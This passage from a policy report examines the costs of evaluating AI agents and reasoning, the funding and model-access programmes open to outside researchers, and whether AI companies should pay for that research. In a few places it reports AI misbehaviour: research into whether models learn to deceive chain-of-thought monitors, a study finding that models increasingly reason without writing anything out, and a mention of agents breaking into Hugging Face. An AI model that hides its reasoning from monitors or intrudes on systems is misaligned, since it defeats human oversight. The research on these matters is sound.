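The best-studied way to reduce cost is to test on fewer, well-chosen tasks. The savings can be very large for tests where the model gives a single answer. Hugging Face reports that researchers could cut the computing for HELM, a large collection of such tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and keep nearly the same ranking of models. Another group reduced a 14,000-question exam to 100 questions with an error of about 2%.

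For agents, Hugging Face estimates a saving of only 2 to 3.5 times, based on a method from *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026). The method keeps the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents solved, because a task that almost every agent passes or fails does little to show which agents are better. The paper reports a slightly smaller saving of about 1.8 to 3.3 times, from removing 44–70% of the tasks. On six benchmarks with cost data, the method would cut the typical cost of testing one agent on all six from about $723 to $276.

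The shorter test ranks agents well but predicts their full scores much less reliably, especially for agents with an unfamiliar scaffold. Rankings from the filtered tasks had an average correlation of 0.94 with those from the full benchmarks, and 0.87 in the worst case. The method needs full results from at least five to ten agents to begin with, and closer to 15 for stable rankings. It fails on benchmarks with few tasks of medium difficulty, and a big jump in ability can make the chosen tasks too easy.

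A more basic objection for research on reasoning is that the filter removes the hardest tasks, which are the ones Apple's experiment studied. A team that wants to find where a model breaks down should not use the filter. The remaining tasks may also be those whose results vary most between runs, in which case some of the saving will have to go on extra repeats.

*EarlyEval* (2026) stops an agent's run once its outcome is predictable. That would suit a leaderboard that only records pass or fail. It would be a poor choice for studying how agents recover from mistakes, since the recovery might come after the run is stopped.

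Batch requests are half price but slower. The delay hardly matters for a thousand separate puzzles, but it matters a lot for an agent, which needs the result of each step before it can take the next and could wait in the queue 40 times in a single run.

Open-weight models can make a hundred repeats affordable, though the results may not hold for the newest commercial models. Researchers also need to run an open-weight model themselves to be sure it doesn't change. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rented models from hosting companies and could not tell which build of a model they were getting, or whether it changed during the experiment.

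Shared records save money without reducing the quality of the original test. Ndzomga's study used about $46,000 worth of agent runs that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard had already paid for and published. Hugging Face complains that developers, academics, auditors and journalists often pay separately for overlapping tests because most publish only a final score. It supports Every Eval Ever, a project that provides a common format for detailed results. But researchers can use old records only for questions that the original set-up covers. If nobody ran the puzzle without a time limit, someone still has to pay for that run. Publishing everything can also put test tasks into the training data of later models.

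The last option, waiting for prices to fall, gives up the chance to learn about a new model while people are deciding how to use it.

Few of these savings help with the most expensive tests, in which an agent trains other models as part of the task. Hugging Face knows of no general way to shorten them. One such benchmark consists of 75 data-science competitions and costs about $5,500 per run, so running it three times on each of six models would cost nearly $100,000.

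### An illustrative annual budget

Hugging Face calculates that running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times instead of once would raise the cost from $40,000 to about $320,000. Doing this every three months would cost $1.28 million a year. The leaderboard has paused tests of new models to work on reliability.

Model use is only part of what a standing programme needs. The table gives a middle case built on the $1.28 million, with a low and a high case on either side. All three depend on these assumptions:

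- **Price of one pass:** the middle case uses the leaderboard's $40,000. The low case assumes that a task filter halves it. The high case doubles it, because Artificial Analysis's cost per task for one model roughly doubled in September 2026 when the company moved to harder tests.
- **Pilots, failed runs and checking:** these add 25% to the model bill. That is much less than for a new experiment, because most of the set-up carries over from one quarter to the next.
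- **Staff:** the low case has four people at $200,000 each, the middle case six at $250,000, and the high case ten at $300,000, including benefits.
- **New private tasks:** each new set costs $200,000. The programme buys one, two or four sets a year.
- **Administration:** this adds 15% to everything else.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over all models and benchmarks | $20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
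| Runs of each combination | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Sweeps a year | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Model use | $320,000 | $1,280,000 | $2,560,000 |
| Pilots, failed runs and checking | $80,000 | $320,000 | $640,000 |
| Staff | $800,000 | $1,500,000 | $3,000,000 |
| New private tasks | $200,000 | $400,000 | $800,000 |
| Administration | $210,000 | $525,000 | $1,050,000 |
| **Total** | **$1,610,000** | **$4,025,000** | **$8,050,000** |

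The staff costs are far above the $100,000 a year used for the puzzle study, because specialists in this work are expensive in the United States. Y Combinator's *ARC Prize Foundation* lists jobs at $150,000 to $250,000 at that organization, which has a team of four and makes and runs the ARC-AGI puzzles.

The programme needs new tasks because private ones eventually leak. Testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to its provider. ARC Prize requires providers not to keep them, but still expects some leakage and releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year. The estimate of $200,000 per set of tasks is the least well supported figure in the budget. Epoch AI's *Funders* records a grant of that size for the pilot of a new benchmark, and a finished benchmark could easily cost more.

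Repeats account for a substantial share of the middle case's cost, but less than half. Running everything once instead of eight times would lower the total only to about $2.4 million, because the programme would still have to pay for its staff and tasks. Running everything 36 times would raise it to about $10.5 million.

Spreading the repeats unevenly would be more sensible. The team could run every combination twice, then add six more runs only for the third of them where the comparison is close. That would halve the cost of each sweep to $160,000 and cut the annual total to about $3.1 million. The team would have to fix the rule for adding runs before seeing any results, so that it couldn't keep adding them until it got the answer it wanted.

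Eight runs would still leave wide margins of error on the smaller benchmarks. With 50 tasks and the same spread of difficulty as in Miller's example, eight runs would reduce the standard error from 7.1 points to 4.6. Two agents would have to differ by about 8 points on those tasks for there to be a good chance of detecting the difference. Some of the money for repeats might be better spent on more tasks.

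The leaderboard's benchmarks also measure what agents can do, which shows little about how models reason. A funder could instead spend the middle case's $1.28 million for model use on about 95 studies like the Tower of Hanoi experiment, at $13,500 each, including six weeks of work. A programme about reasoning should probably include fewer full sweeps than this budget covers and more small, controlled experiments.

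### How the budget compares with real ones

Cottier, whose research Epoch AI publishes, did not show how he reached his estimate of perhaps millions of dollars a year. All three cases are consistent with it, but so would be almost any figure between $1 million and $10 million, so the estimate is useful mainly as a check that the budget is not wildly wrong.

Actual spending is a better test. Epoch AI (2026) reports that it spent $5 million in 2025 and had 21 full-time staff, or about $240,000 per person. The money paid for benchmark work, databases of AI data centres, a model of the economy, a newsletter and research for clients. The middle case would spend four-fifths as much on testing alone, with fewer than a third of the staff. Most of the difference is the cost of using the models. Epoch AI received $600,000 for computing in July 2026, less than half of the $1.28 million in the middle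 case. Unless it has other sources of model use, it probably runs fewer repeats or cheaper tests.

METR, a non-profit that tests the most advanced AI agents, spent $8.23 million in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, which gives figures from METR's tax filing. About half went on pay. The listed technical staff each received about $145,000 to $270,000, including pay from related organizations, so the budget's staff costs look realistic. METR's total spending is close to the high case, but METR also develops new measurement methods and investigates incidents with AI developers, which would cost extra in a programme of regular tests.

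## Who pays for outside research now, and what do companies give?

In late 2026, most of the money for outside research on AI models goes to safety, and funders set little aside for experiments on how models reason. OpenAI and Anthropic usually give successful applicants no more than $1,000 of free model use, which is enough for a small puzzle study but not for a serious comparison of agents. Far larger sums go to alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. Researchers who study reasoning can sometimes get some of that money by tying their project to a risk. But outside researchers cannot buy some of what they need, including the full chains of thought of the best-known commercial models.

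### Free credits from the model companies

OpenAI offers up to $1,000 of credits for research on responsible deployment, reducing risks, and AI's effects on society. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants must belong to a university, another research organization, or a non-profit that does research. The company is especially interested in applicants with little funding or institutional support. Credits work on any of its public models and expire after 12 months.

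OpenAI reviews applications every three months, and successful applicants get their credits about four to six weeks after a review ends. Someone who just misses a review could wait about four months, which is longer than OpenAI took to replace GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026.

Anthropic also gives $1,000 in credits, or more in rare cases, but only for safety and alignment topics that it considers a high priority. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* says the company reviews applications once a month and receives thousands a month, sometimes thousands in a single week. The company doesn't explain its refusals. A research programme with many members applies for a single account and divides the credits among them. Researchers in other fields can use the models but have to pay.

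Google's Gemini Academic Program gives academic staff and doctoral students credits and higher rate limits, which let them send more requests in a given time. Google does not limit the programme to safety research, and *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research* lists no fixed amount. A copy of Google's developer page at Tech Dev Notes (2026) shows the programme was still open in June 2026.

The largest award of credits for research on models comes from a smaller company, Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes open-weight models and sells Tinker, a service for retraining such models. In August 2026 it offered up to $50,000 of Tinker credits per project for safety research on open-weight models.

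Two of the topics suggested in Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) are close to research on reasoning. One is whether a model that learns planning, tool use and specialist knowledge separately can combine them into a dangerous ability that nobody showed it. The other is whether models learn to deceive monitors that read their chains of thought, and whether they then deceive monitors on new tasks too. Tinker users can change a model's weights, so they can test how training alters its reasoning. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's programme covers this kind of work.

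OpenAI's biggest offer to scientists is meant to support science in general, not specifically research on how AI models reason. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI opens new ChatGPT for Academic Researchers program to 100,000 scientists* (2026) describes a $250 million initiative that includes free use of ChatGPT for 100,000 researchers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* gives the current terms. Since 23 November 2026, an approved researcher has been able to get three Plus seats for up to 12 months, one for personal use and two for colleagues. At $20 a month each, the seats would be worth up to $720.

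A chat subscription can help a researcher write code or summarize papers, but it is poorly suited to experiments on the model, which need thousands of requests with the same instructions and settings. The $250 million therefore mostly supports research that uses AI, so counting it as support for research on AI would be misleading.

### What $1,000 of credits is worth

Companies value credits at the price a customer would pay, which is usually more than the computing costs them. They don't normally publish that cost, but they sell batch requests at half price, which suggests that the ordinary price leaves a good margin. If computing cost 40% of the list price, a $1,000 award would cost the company $400 if all the credits were used, and less if some expired. The cost would be higher if the company was short of chips, because every free request would then take the place of a paid one.

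Credits can also be worth less than list price to the researcher, because cash would let a team choose its models. $1,000 buys 20 million output tokens from an expensive frontier model at $50 per million, or about 5.6 billion from gpt-oss-120b at the $0.18 per million that Rodionov and colleagues paid. A team that needs many repeats of a simple experiment might much prefer the cheaper model, but it can't buy those tokens with credits for someone else's model.

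The same limit would affect the Tower of Hanoi study. If its three models came from three companies, each company's share of the $1,500 model bill would be $500. A $1,000 award from one company would save the team $500, and the team could not spend the remaining $500 of credits on the other two models. Awards from all three companies would cover the whole model bill, which is only 11% of the study's cost.

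Credits run out much faster in research on agents. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt, a $1,000 award pays for about 540 attempts. Detecting a 2-point difference between two agents on 500 tasks took about 9,000 attempts. The research-mathematics agents cost $185 per problem, so the same award would cover five problems.

A small award can still make the difference between a project happening and not happening. Chun and Elkins needed only about $65 of model use for all ten of their experiments, and a doctoral student whose university already pays a salary may need money only for model use. For researchers like these, a faster decision could be more useful than a larger award.

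### Grants that can pay salaries

On 11 June 2026 Google DeepMind and four partners announced a call for research on what happens when many AI agents interact. The partners are Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) gives the joint total as up to $10 million, which should not be counted as Google's contribution alone.

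The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* let teams request up to $300,000, or between $300,000 and $1 million, over one or two years. Universities and other non-profit organizations can lead projects, while companies can only be partners. The money can pay for salaries, doctoral students, cloud computing and equipment, and researchers normally keep the rights to what they produce.

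Schmidt Sciences, which manages the call, pays multi-year grants one year at a time and bases later funding on progress. It also limits overheads, the share a university takes for buildings and administration, to 10%. Many universities charge more and would have to make up the difference.

A grant of $300,000 could pay for 22 studies like the Tower of Hanoi experiment, including the labour. But the call is about agents that belong to different people and may cooperate, compete or collude, so a study of how a single model solves a puzzle would not qualify.

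On 15 October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026), a private funder of mathematics and basic science, announced a $15 million effort with OpenAI and Anthropic to help mathematicians deal with AI. On 6 October OpenAI had published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by its models, and the next day it withdrew three of them because of a mistaken plus or minus sign. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) quotes the Association for Human Mathematics: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done."

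The $15 million is a mix of money and resources. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026) reports that OpenAI pledged $5 million and that both OpenAI and Anthropic will also provide AI tools and computing. The original announcements gave no separate figure for Anthropic. A Chinese article from November, 新智元's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), puts Anthropic's share at $5 million, including cash, computing and access to Claude. Without a breakdown, outsiders can't tell how much of that share is cash that could pay mathematicians.

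The Simons Foundation will choose the recipients from proposals and support workshops, conferences and other activities. The work is badly needed. According to 新智元, OpenAI's models had tried about 4,000 problems, and only about 42% of the main results came with material for the proof checker Lean. But a mathematician can establish that a proof is correct and useful without learning whether the model planned it, recalled parts of it from its training data, or kept trying until something worked.

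The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI and owns a large stake in it, could eventually spend much more than any of these programmes. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion to health research and what it calls AI resilience. It did not give a timetable or a separate amount for outside research on models. Companies also sponsor some of the benchmarks that outsiders use, including ARC-AGI and FrontierMath.

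### Philanthropy and the price of AI shares

Coefficient Giving made the largest grant described here, committing $160 million in July 2026 to Resolution, a non-profit that had started work a month earlier. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, *Resolution lands $160M commitment*, 2026).

According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the grant guarantees $108 million. The other $52 million depends on how well Resolution recruits and how much computing it needs. Resolution plans to use AI systems to help develop theories of alignment and to test ideas in experiments, without training large models. It will pass a small part of the money to other groups. The grant was confirmed only six weeks after the first conversation.

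$160 million would pay for the middle-case testing programme for 40 years, at about $4 million a year. Resolution is working on a different problem, though some of its experiments may well help explain reasoning. The grant shows that a philanthropic funder can provide this much money quickly when it considers a problem important enough.

Coefficient Giving has been open to more direct work on how models perform. In a call for research on evaluations, now closed, it invited proposals on how abilities relate to one another, how they change as models grow, and how much scaffolds and prompts add. For those topics, it accepted research on general abilities if the lessons could carry over to dangerous ones. For new benchmarks, it wanted agent tasks with a direct link to catastrophe, such as cyberattacks or automated AI research. A puzzle study would have had a chance as research on those topics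 but almost none as a new benchmark.

Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Wendy Schmidt and Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, also funds basic research on AI safety. In February 2025 it announced $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. The researchers also got computing power from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and access to OpenAI's models. Adding cash to credits addresses the main weakness of credits, which is that they can't pay the people who use them.

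Most of Coefficient Giving's money so far has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. The next major donors may be people who own shares in AI companies. While a company is private, its founders and early employees can be very rich on paper but have few chances to sell their shares. Once it lists on a stock exchange, they can eventually sell the shares or give them to a foundation, and the size of their gifts then depends on the share price.

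Berger told Smith (2026), in the interview *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that he expects this new wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that the figure is a projection and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public.

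Only some of the $40 billion would go to AI safety. Semafor's *Tech IPOs set up windfall for effective-altruist philanthropy* (2026) forecasts that tens of billions of dollars will reach effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar. Its supporters also pay for mosquito nets, eye surgery and animal welfare, so experiments on reasoning would compete with all of these for money.

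The value of pledged shares is also uncertain. If a founder pledged shares worth $10 billion and the price then fell by 40%, the recipients would get shares worth $6 billion.

Stan describes independent scrutiny as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations." The example is Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate. One advantage of the link to share prices is that more money would arrive when the industry is growing and there is more to test. In a slump, though, donors might cut their grants while millions of people were still using the models. A testing group with permanent staff would be safer with a few years' funding in reserve, or with a funder whose wealth comes from outside AI.

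### Public money

In January 2024 the US National Science Foundation opened a pilot of the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers data, models and time on government and company computers. OpenAI promised the pilot up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluation and effects on society. The pilot suits experiments on open-weight models, where computing is often the main cost apart from staff, but its awards don't pay salaries.

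Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also funds outside researchers. Its Alignment Project started in July 2025 with £15 million from the institute and its partners, and offers grants of up to £1 million. OpenAI added $7.5 million in February 2026. Its *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the money as support for ideas that people can pursue outside the frontier companies. AISI's separate Challenge Fund offered up to £200,000 per project, from a total of £5 million, for work on the safety and security of AI systems.

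Canada set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. Part of this pays for outside research through CIFAR, a Canadian research organization. The institute is also a partner in the Alignment Project. Its budget averages C$10 million a year for all its work, so even a national institute could not easily pay for a full testing programme as well.

One American proposal would fund research on reasoning more directly. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025) includes how AI systems "learn, reason, and exhibit diverse capabilities" among the research priorities it suggests for the government. Two federal agencies would lead a consortium, and companies would contribute model access and credits. The companies would get early access to the results and keep the right to use them commercially. A linked fellowship would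 cost about $40 million a year and could begin with $5–10 million.

Kraprayoon argues that the market will not provide enough of this research because it is expensive and produces little that a company can sell soon. That is a reasonable argument for public money, but the memo is a proposal and did not create a fund.

The table lists the main programmes. The amounts can't be meaningfully added up because they mix single awards with whole budgets, cash with credits, and one-year with multi-year commitments.

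| Programme | Amount | What recipients get | Could it support an experiment on reasoning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researcher access, 2026 terms | Up to $1,000 per award | Credits | Yes, with a link to deployment, risk or society |
| Anthropic researcher access, 2026 terms | $1,000, rarely more | Credits | Only with a link to safety or alignment |
| Gemini Academic Program, open in June 2026 | No fixed amount advertised | Credits and higher rate limits | Yes, for academics |
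| Thinking Machines, August 2026 | Up to $50,000 per project | Credits for retraining open-weight models | Yes, with a link to safety |
| Multi-agent call, June 2026 | Up to $10 million in total | Cash | Only on groups of agents |
| Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic, October 2026 | $15 million in total | Cash, computing and model access | Mainly checks AI's mathematics |
| Coefficient Giving to Resolution, July 2026 | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | Cash | Possibly, as part of alignment research |
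| Schmidt Sciences, February 2025 | $10 million in total | Cash, computing and model access | Yes, as part of safety research |
| Alignment Project, since July 2025 | £15 million at the start | Cash and computing | Yes, with a link to alignment |
| National AI Research Resource pilot, since January 2024 | Varies by award | Computing, data and models | Yes, especially on open-weight models |

This table has few options for a researcher with no interest in safety. For everyone else, the sensible plan is to combine credits for commercial models, computing for open-weight ones, and salaries from a university or a safety grant. Each has its own application and timetable, so some of the support may arrive after the models have changed.

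### Permission to experiment

Free credits don't exempt a researcher from a company's ordinary rules. These rules rarely matter in a puzzle study, but they can stop red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Anthropic applies its usual enforcement when an account sends too many prompts that break its usage policy. To avoid this, researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption, and those who study how to get past a model's safeguards can apply to the company's bug bounty programme, which pays for reports of such weaknesses.

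The exemption favours people with contacts inside the company, who may not be the most independent critics. OpenAI also holds researchers to its usage policy and tells those who lose access by mistake to appeal. A team in the middle of an experiment could lose weeks while it appeals.

Asking a model about its reasoning can put a user's access at risk. In September 2024, soon after the release of o1, Ars Technica reported that OpenAI was warning users who tried to make the model reveal its hidden chain of thought, and threatening to withdraw their access if they continued. A researcher might ask the same questions as an ordinary part of an experiment.

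Both companies' terms also forbid customers from using a model's answers to train a competing model. This can make some experiments legally doubtful, such as training a small model on a large model's reasoning to see which habits the small model picks up.

### Hidden reasoning and the EU code

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sell ordinary customers a model's answer and sometimes a summary of its reasoning, but not the raw chain of thought, so a larger budget does not buy access to it. The companies worry that competitors would use the full text to train their own models, and that worry applies to paying customers as much as to those with free credits.

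The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes further than any of the researcher programmes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Companies that sign the code's chapter on safety agree to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to:

- their most capable models on the market
- those models' chains of thought, where they exist
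- versions with the fewest safeguards, where they exist

The companies also agree not to train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and not to take legal action against evaluators who publish their findings and follow certain rules, such as the company's policy on reporting weaknesses.

This would solve much of the problem for a researcher whom a company accepted. But the companies publish their own selection criteria and choose the evaluators, and the code does not define how many evaluators are adequate. The access is also for studying systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control over AI. A team could argue that a model's ability to reason without showing it bears on those risks, but would have a harder time arguing that river-crossing puzzles do.

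The code is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they meet their duties under EU law. It is still the best existing basis for an outsider's request to see a chain of thought, because companies that have signed it have already accepted the principle.

### Retired models and closed weights

Researchers cannot use credits to run a model that its provider has switched off. OpenAI's credits last 12 months, which is longer than some flagship models stay current. Teams that plan an exact replication should therefore run it before writing up the rest of their work, even if they have to pay for it themselves.

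In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. This keeps future experiments possible, but Anthropic did not promise outsiders access to those models after retirement, so a failed replication could remain unexplained even though the company still had the original model. Restoring old models for a few weeks a year would be a cheap way to provide that access if enough researchers shared the same weeks, though each model would still need suitable computers and some engineering time.

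The weights of current commercial models are even harder to reach. Anthropic's researcher programme does not cover non-public models or fine-tuning (training a model further for a particular purpose). The company gives access to unreleased models only to a very limited number of partners that test them before launch. Coefficient Giving expects tighter security to make outside access harder still. Companies have reason to be cautious, because someone who stole the weights could run the model without safeguards.

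Recent results from AISI, one of the institutes that test models before release, make the lack of access to weights more serious. In December 2026, its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

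One of those properties is that a model needs to write out its working to solve a hard problem. The researchers had models answer mathematics problems without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Earlier models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes.

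The finding makes a full chain of thought less valuable as evidence. If a model can solve a 40-minute problem without writing anything down, the text it does write may leave out much of the work. Deleting or altering steps would still show whether the model depends on them, but researchers need to study the model's internal workings to find out what else it was doing. A computing grant would help them do this with an open-weight model, but with GPT-6 Astra they would first need OpenAI to give them access.

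## Should large AI companies pay for independent research on their models?

Large AI companies have good reasons to support outside research on their models, but the reasons depend on the kind of support. Companies have little excuse for blocking honest research, and there is a strong case for giving researchers access that nobody else can provide. The case for paying is strongest for large studies that would benefit many companies, and much weaker for a puzzle experiment that costs a few thousand dollars.

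### Four kinds of support

When people say that companies should support independent research, they may mean any of four duties:

- giving cash, which can pay for anything a study needs, including salaries
- giving credits, which pay only for use of the company's own models
- giving access to things that are not for sale, such as raw chains of thought or a retired model
- not blocking research, for example by closing a researcher's account or threatening to sue

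A company can fulfil one of these duties and neglect another. Credits are of little use, for example, if the company suspends a researcher's account when they ask how the model reached its answer.

Allowing independent research costs a company very little. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for a safe harbour, which would protect people who test models in the public interest, much as outside testers of computer security are protected. More than 350 researchers and advocates had asked for one in an open letter in March 2024. Companies can fairly object that a criminal could pose as a researcher. That justifies conditions, such as requiring researchers to report a dangerous weakness privately first, but it doesn't justify punishing someone for asking a model to explain a puzzle.

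### Paying to understand a risk

One argument for company funding starts from responsibility:

1. AI companies expose people to risks that those people did not choose.
2. Anyone who exposes others to a risk should pay to find out how serious it is.
3. Independent research on the companies' models helps to show how serious the risks are.
4. AI companies should therefore pay for some of that research.

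*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the people harmed by AI are usually not the ones who profit from it. Its examples include residents who pay more for electricity because they live near a data centre and workers who lose their jobs to AI. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, likewise sees taxes as a way to make companies pay "their fair share".

Experiments on reasoning would not lower anyone's electricity bill, so the argument works only if the research is connected to the risk. That connection is clear for a study of whether a model can hide its plans from a monitor, but much less clear for a study of how it solves a river-crossing puzzle. The best reply is that companies should pay only for research on dangers, and people who are simply curious about reasoning should find money elsewhere. This line is hard to draw in practice. Experiments that delete steps from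 a chain of thought began as basic research, but they now help show whether people can monitor a model by reading what it writes.

New York has passed a law that will make large AI companies pay for oversight, though not for research. From 1 January 2027, the RAISE Act will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to pay a share of the cost of administering the Act. A company that doesn't pay on time can face a penalty of $1,000 a day on top of what it owes, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

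### Trust and the means to pay

Companies may also have selfish reasons to pay. Customers and regulators tend to believe an outsider's findings more than a company's own, and their trust helps the company sell its products. If a company benefits from research this way, it should help pay for it.

Mace AI (2026), a small company that tests AI agents, gave a reason of this kind for funding a doctoral student at the University of Virginia. Its chief scientist, Greg Frank, wants universities to develop methods that others can inspect and verify. The fellowship is also good advertising for a company that sells testing, which is consistent with an argument based on self-interest.

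*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes a larger example from nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American plant operators realized that an accident at one plant could damage the whole industry's reputation. They set up an institute that inspects plants, does research and spreads good practice. The insurer that the operators jointly own requires its customers to belong. Trout stresses that government regulators, who could revoke a plant's licence, were an important reason this worked.

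Companies gain most from good news, which weakens this argument. A company that funds research to win trust has a reason to stop after an embarrassing result, so self-interest may get a programme started but can't be relied on to keep it going.

Another argument is that the companies are wealthy, and should fund important research if they can do so at almost no cost to themselves. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10–50 million by the paper's estimate. If five companies gave $10 million each, the $50 million would pay for the middle-case testing programme 12 times over.

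But being rich does not make a company responsible for any particular cause. By the same reasoning, AI companies should pay for mosquito nets. Once another argument has shown that a company should pay, its wealth is a good reason to reject the claim that it can't afford to. Wealth also doesn't determine how much the company should pay. In 2023, leading AI researchers asked companies and governments to put at least a third of their AI research and development money into safety and ethical use, Reuters reported in *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say*. That would be far more than 0.05% of capital spending.

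### What only the companies can provide

Some experiments need material that only the developer has and that no outside grant can buy. If the developer can provide this material safely and at a reasonable cost, it has a duty to provide it, and nobody else can fulfill that duty.

Brundage and colleagues note that developers decide how much outsiders can see. Even researchers with ordinary API access face very low request limits. Providers sometimes update a model halfway through a test, or switch to a weaker version without telling users when their systems are busy. Recording which version produced each answer would solve part of this problem and cost a company little.

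Companies' promises about access tend to be weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25% on having outsiders replicate its evaluations. OpenAI's promise to work with outside evaluators applied only when OpenAI decided that a model needed deeper testing.

Companies have a strong security argument against giving outside researchers access, since thieves might take the weights and competitors might copy the raw reasoning. This justifies tight control of the weights, but it is a weaker reason to refuse all access. Koivula and Tlaie suggest secure test environments and methods for analysing encrypted data. Even providing access would therefore cost money, because someone has to build and run these tools.

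Recent American bills would mostly give access to auditors and officials. The version of the FRONTIER Act introduced in July 2026 would require the largest developers to hire a licensed verifier and let it see unredacted records at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary, FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a newer draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies.

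An earlier draft contains a more useful precedent for researchers. It would require large developers to give model access to people who maintain important open-source software, so that they could improve the software's security, according to the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. These maintainers are neither auditors nor officials. Although none of these bills is law, a similar clause could cover scientists who study how models reason.

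This argument does not support giving cash. A university can pay a researcher's salary, but it can't supply OpenAI's raw chains of thought.

### Why no company would pay alone

Published research is what economists call a public good, because everyone can use it and one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. A company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit, so it may refuse to pay even when the research is worth far more than it costs.

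Suppose a study costs $4 million, about as much as a year of the middle-case testing programme, and its results are worth $2 million to each of five companies. Five is realistic because the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly that many frontier laboratories. The results are worth $10 million to the five companies combined, $6 million more than the study costs. The table shows what happens if some of the companies share the cost equally and publish the results.

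| Companies that pay | Cost to each payer | Net gain to each payer | Gain to each company that doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4 million | −$2 million | $2 million |
| 2 | $2 million | 0 | $2 million |
| 3 | $1.33 million | $0.67 million | $2 million |
| 4 | $1 million | $1 million | $2 million |
| 5 | $0.8 million | $1.2 million | – |

No company would fund the study alone, because it would lose $2 million. If all five paid, each would gain $1.2 million, but a company that let the other four pay would gain $2 million. If every company waits for the others to pay, the study won't happen.

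The companies could each promise $0.8 million on condition that all five take part. A company that refused would cancel the study and lose its $1.2 million gain. But if one refused, the other four would still gain $1 million each by going ahead without it, so a company that expects them to do so has a reason to refuse.

Trout thinks this problem probably leaves exploratory safety research short of money, because the costs come early and the benefits spread to competitors. He infers this from general economics, not from data on AI companies' spending. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) mathematically models a market with one AI provider and several competing firms that build products on its AI. The provider may invest too little in safety because it is not fully paid for the benefits. Competition generally leads the other firms to invest more in safety than would maximize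 the industry's profits. Companies therefore don't always spend too little on safety, but competitors can use published research more easily than another company's safer product, so the research is more likely to lack funding.

The $2 million figure is invented, and the real values would be hard to discover. If a company knows its bill depends on how much it says the research is worth, it has a reason to say very little. If the study were worth $0.6 million to each company, or $3 million in total, the companies would be right not to pay for it unless other people also benefited.

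The study would probably benefit other people too. If it is worth another $20 million to the public, the companies receive a third of the $30 million total benefit. If each group paid in proportion to its benefit, the companies would pay $1.33 million and taxpayers $2.67 million. The public-good argument shows that someone has to organize the payment, but not that companies should pay all of it.

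Companies also should not have a veto. If the study exposed a fault that cost one company $3 million and was still worth $2 million to each of the other four, its net value to the five companies would be $5 million. That is still more than the study cost, but the company with the fault would veto it.

Free-riding is little of a problem for cheap studies. A company that expected $20,000 of benefit from the $13,500 Tower of Hanoi experiment would have reason to pay for it alone. If no company does, the reason is probably something other than free-riding.

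### A job for taxpayers?

One argument for having taxpayers fund this research is that AI will affect everyone, and governments normally pay for research that benefits everyone. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told a London audience in November 2025 that state investment in research on AI risks was the "most important project for the future of humanity" (Hersey, 2025, *Govt action on AI risks is humanity's most important project, Bengio says*).

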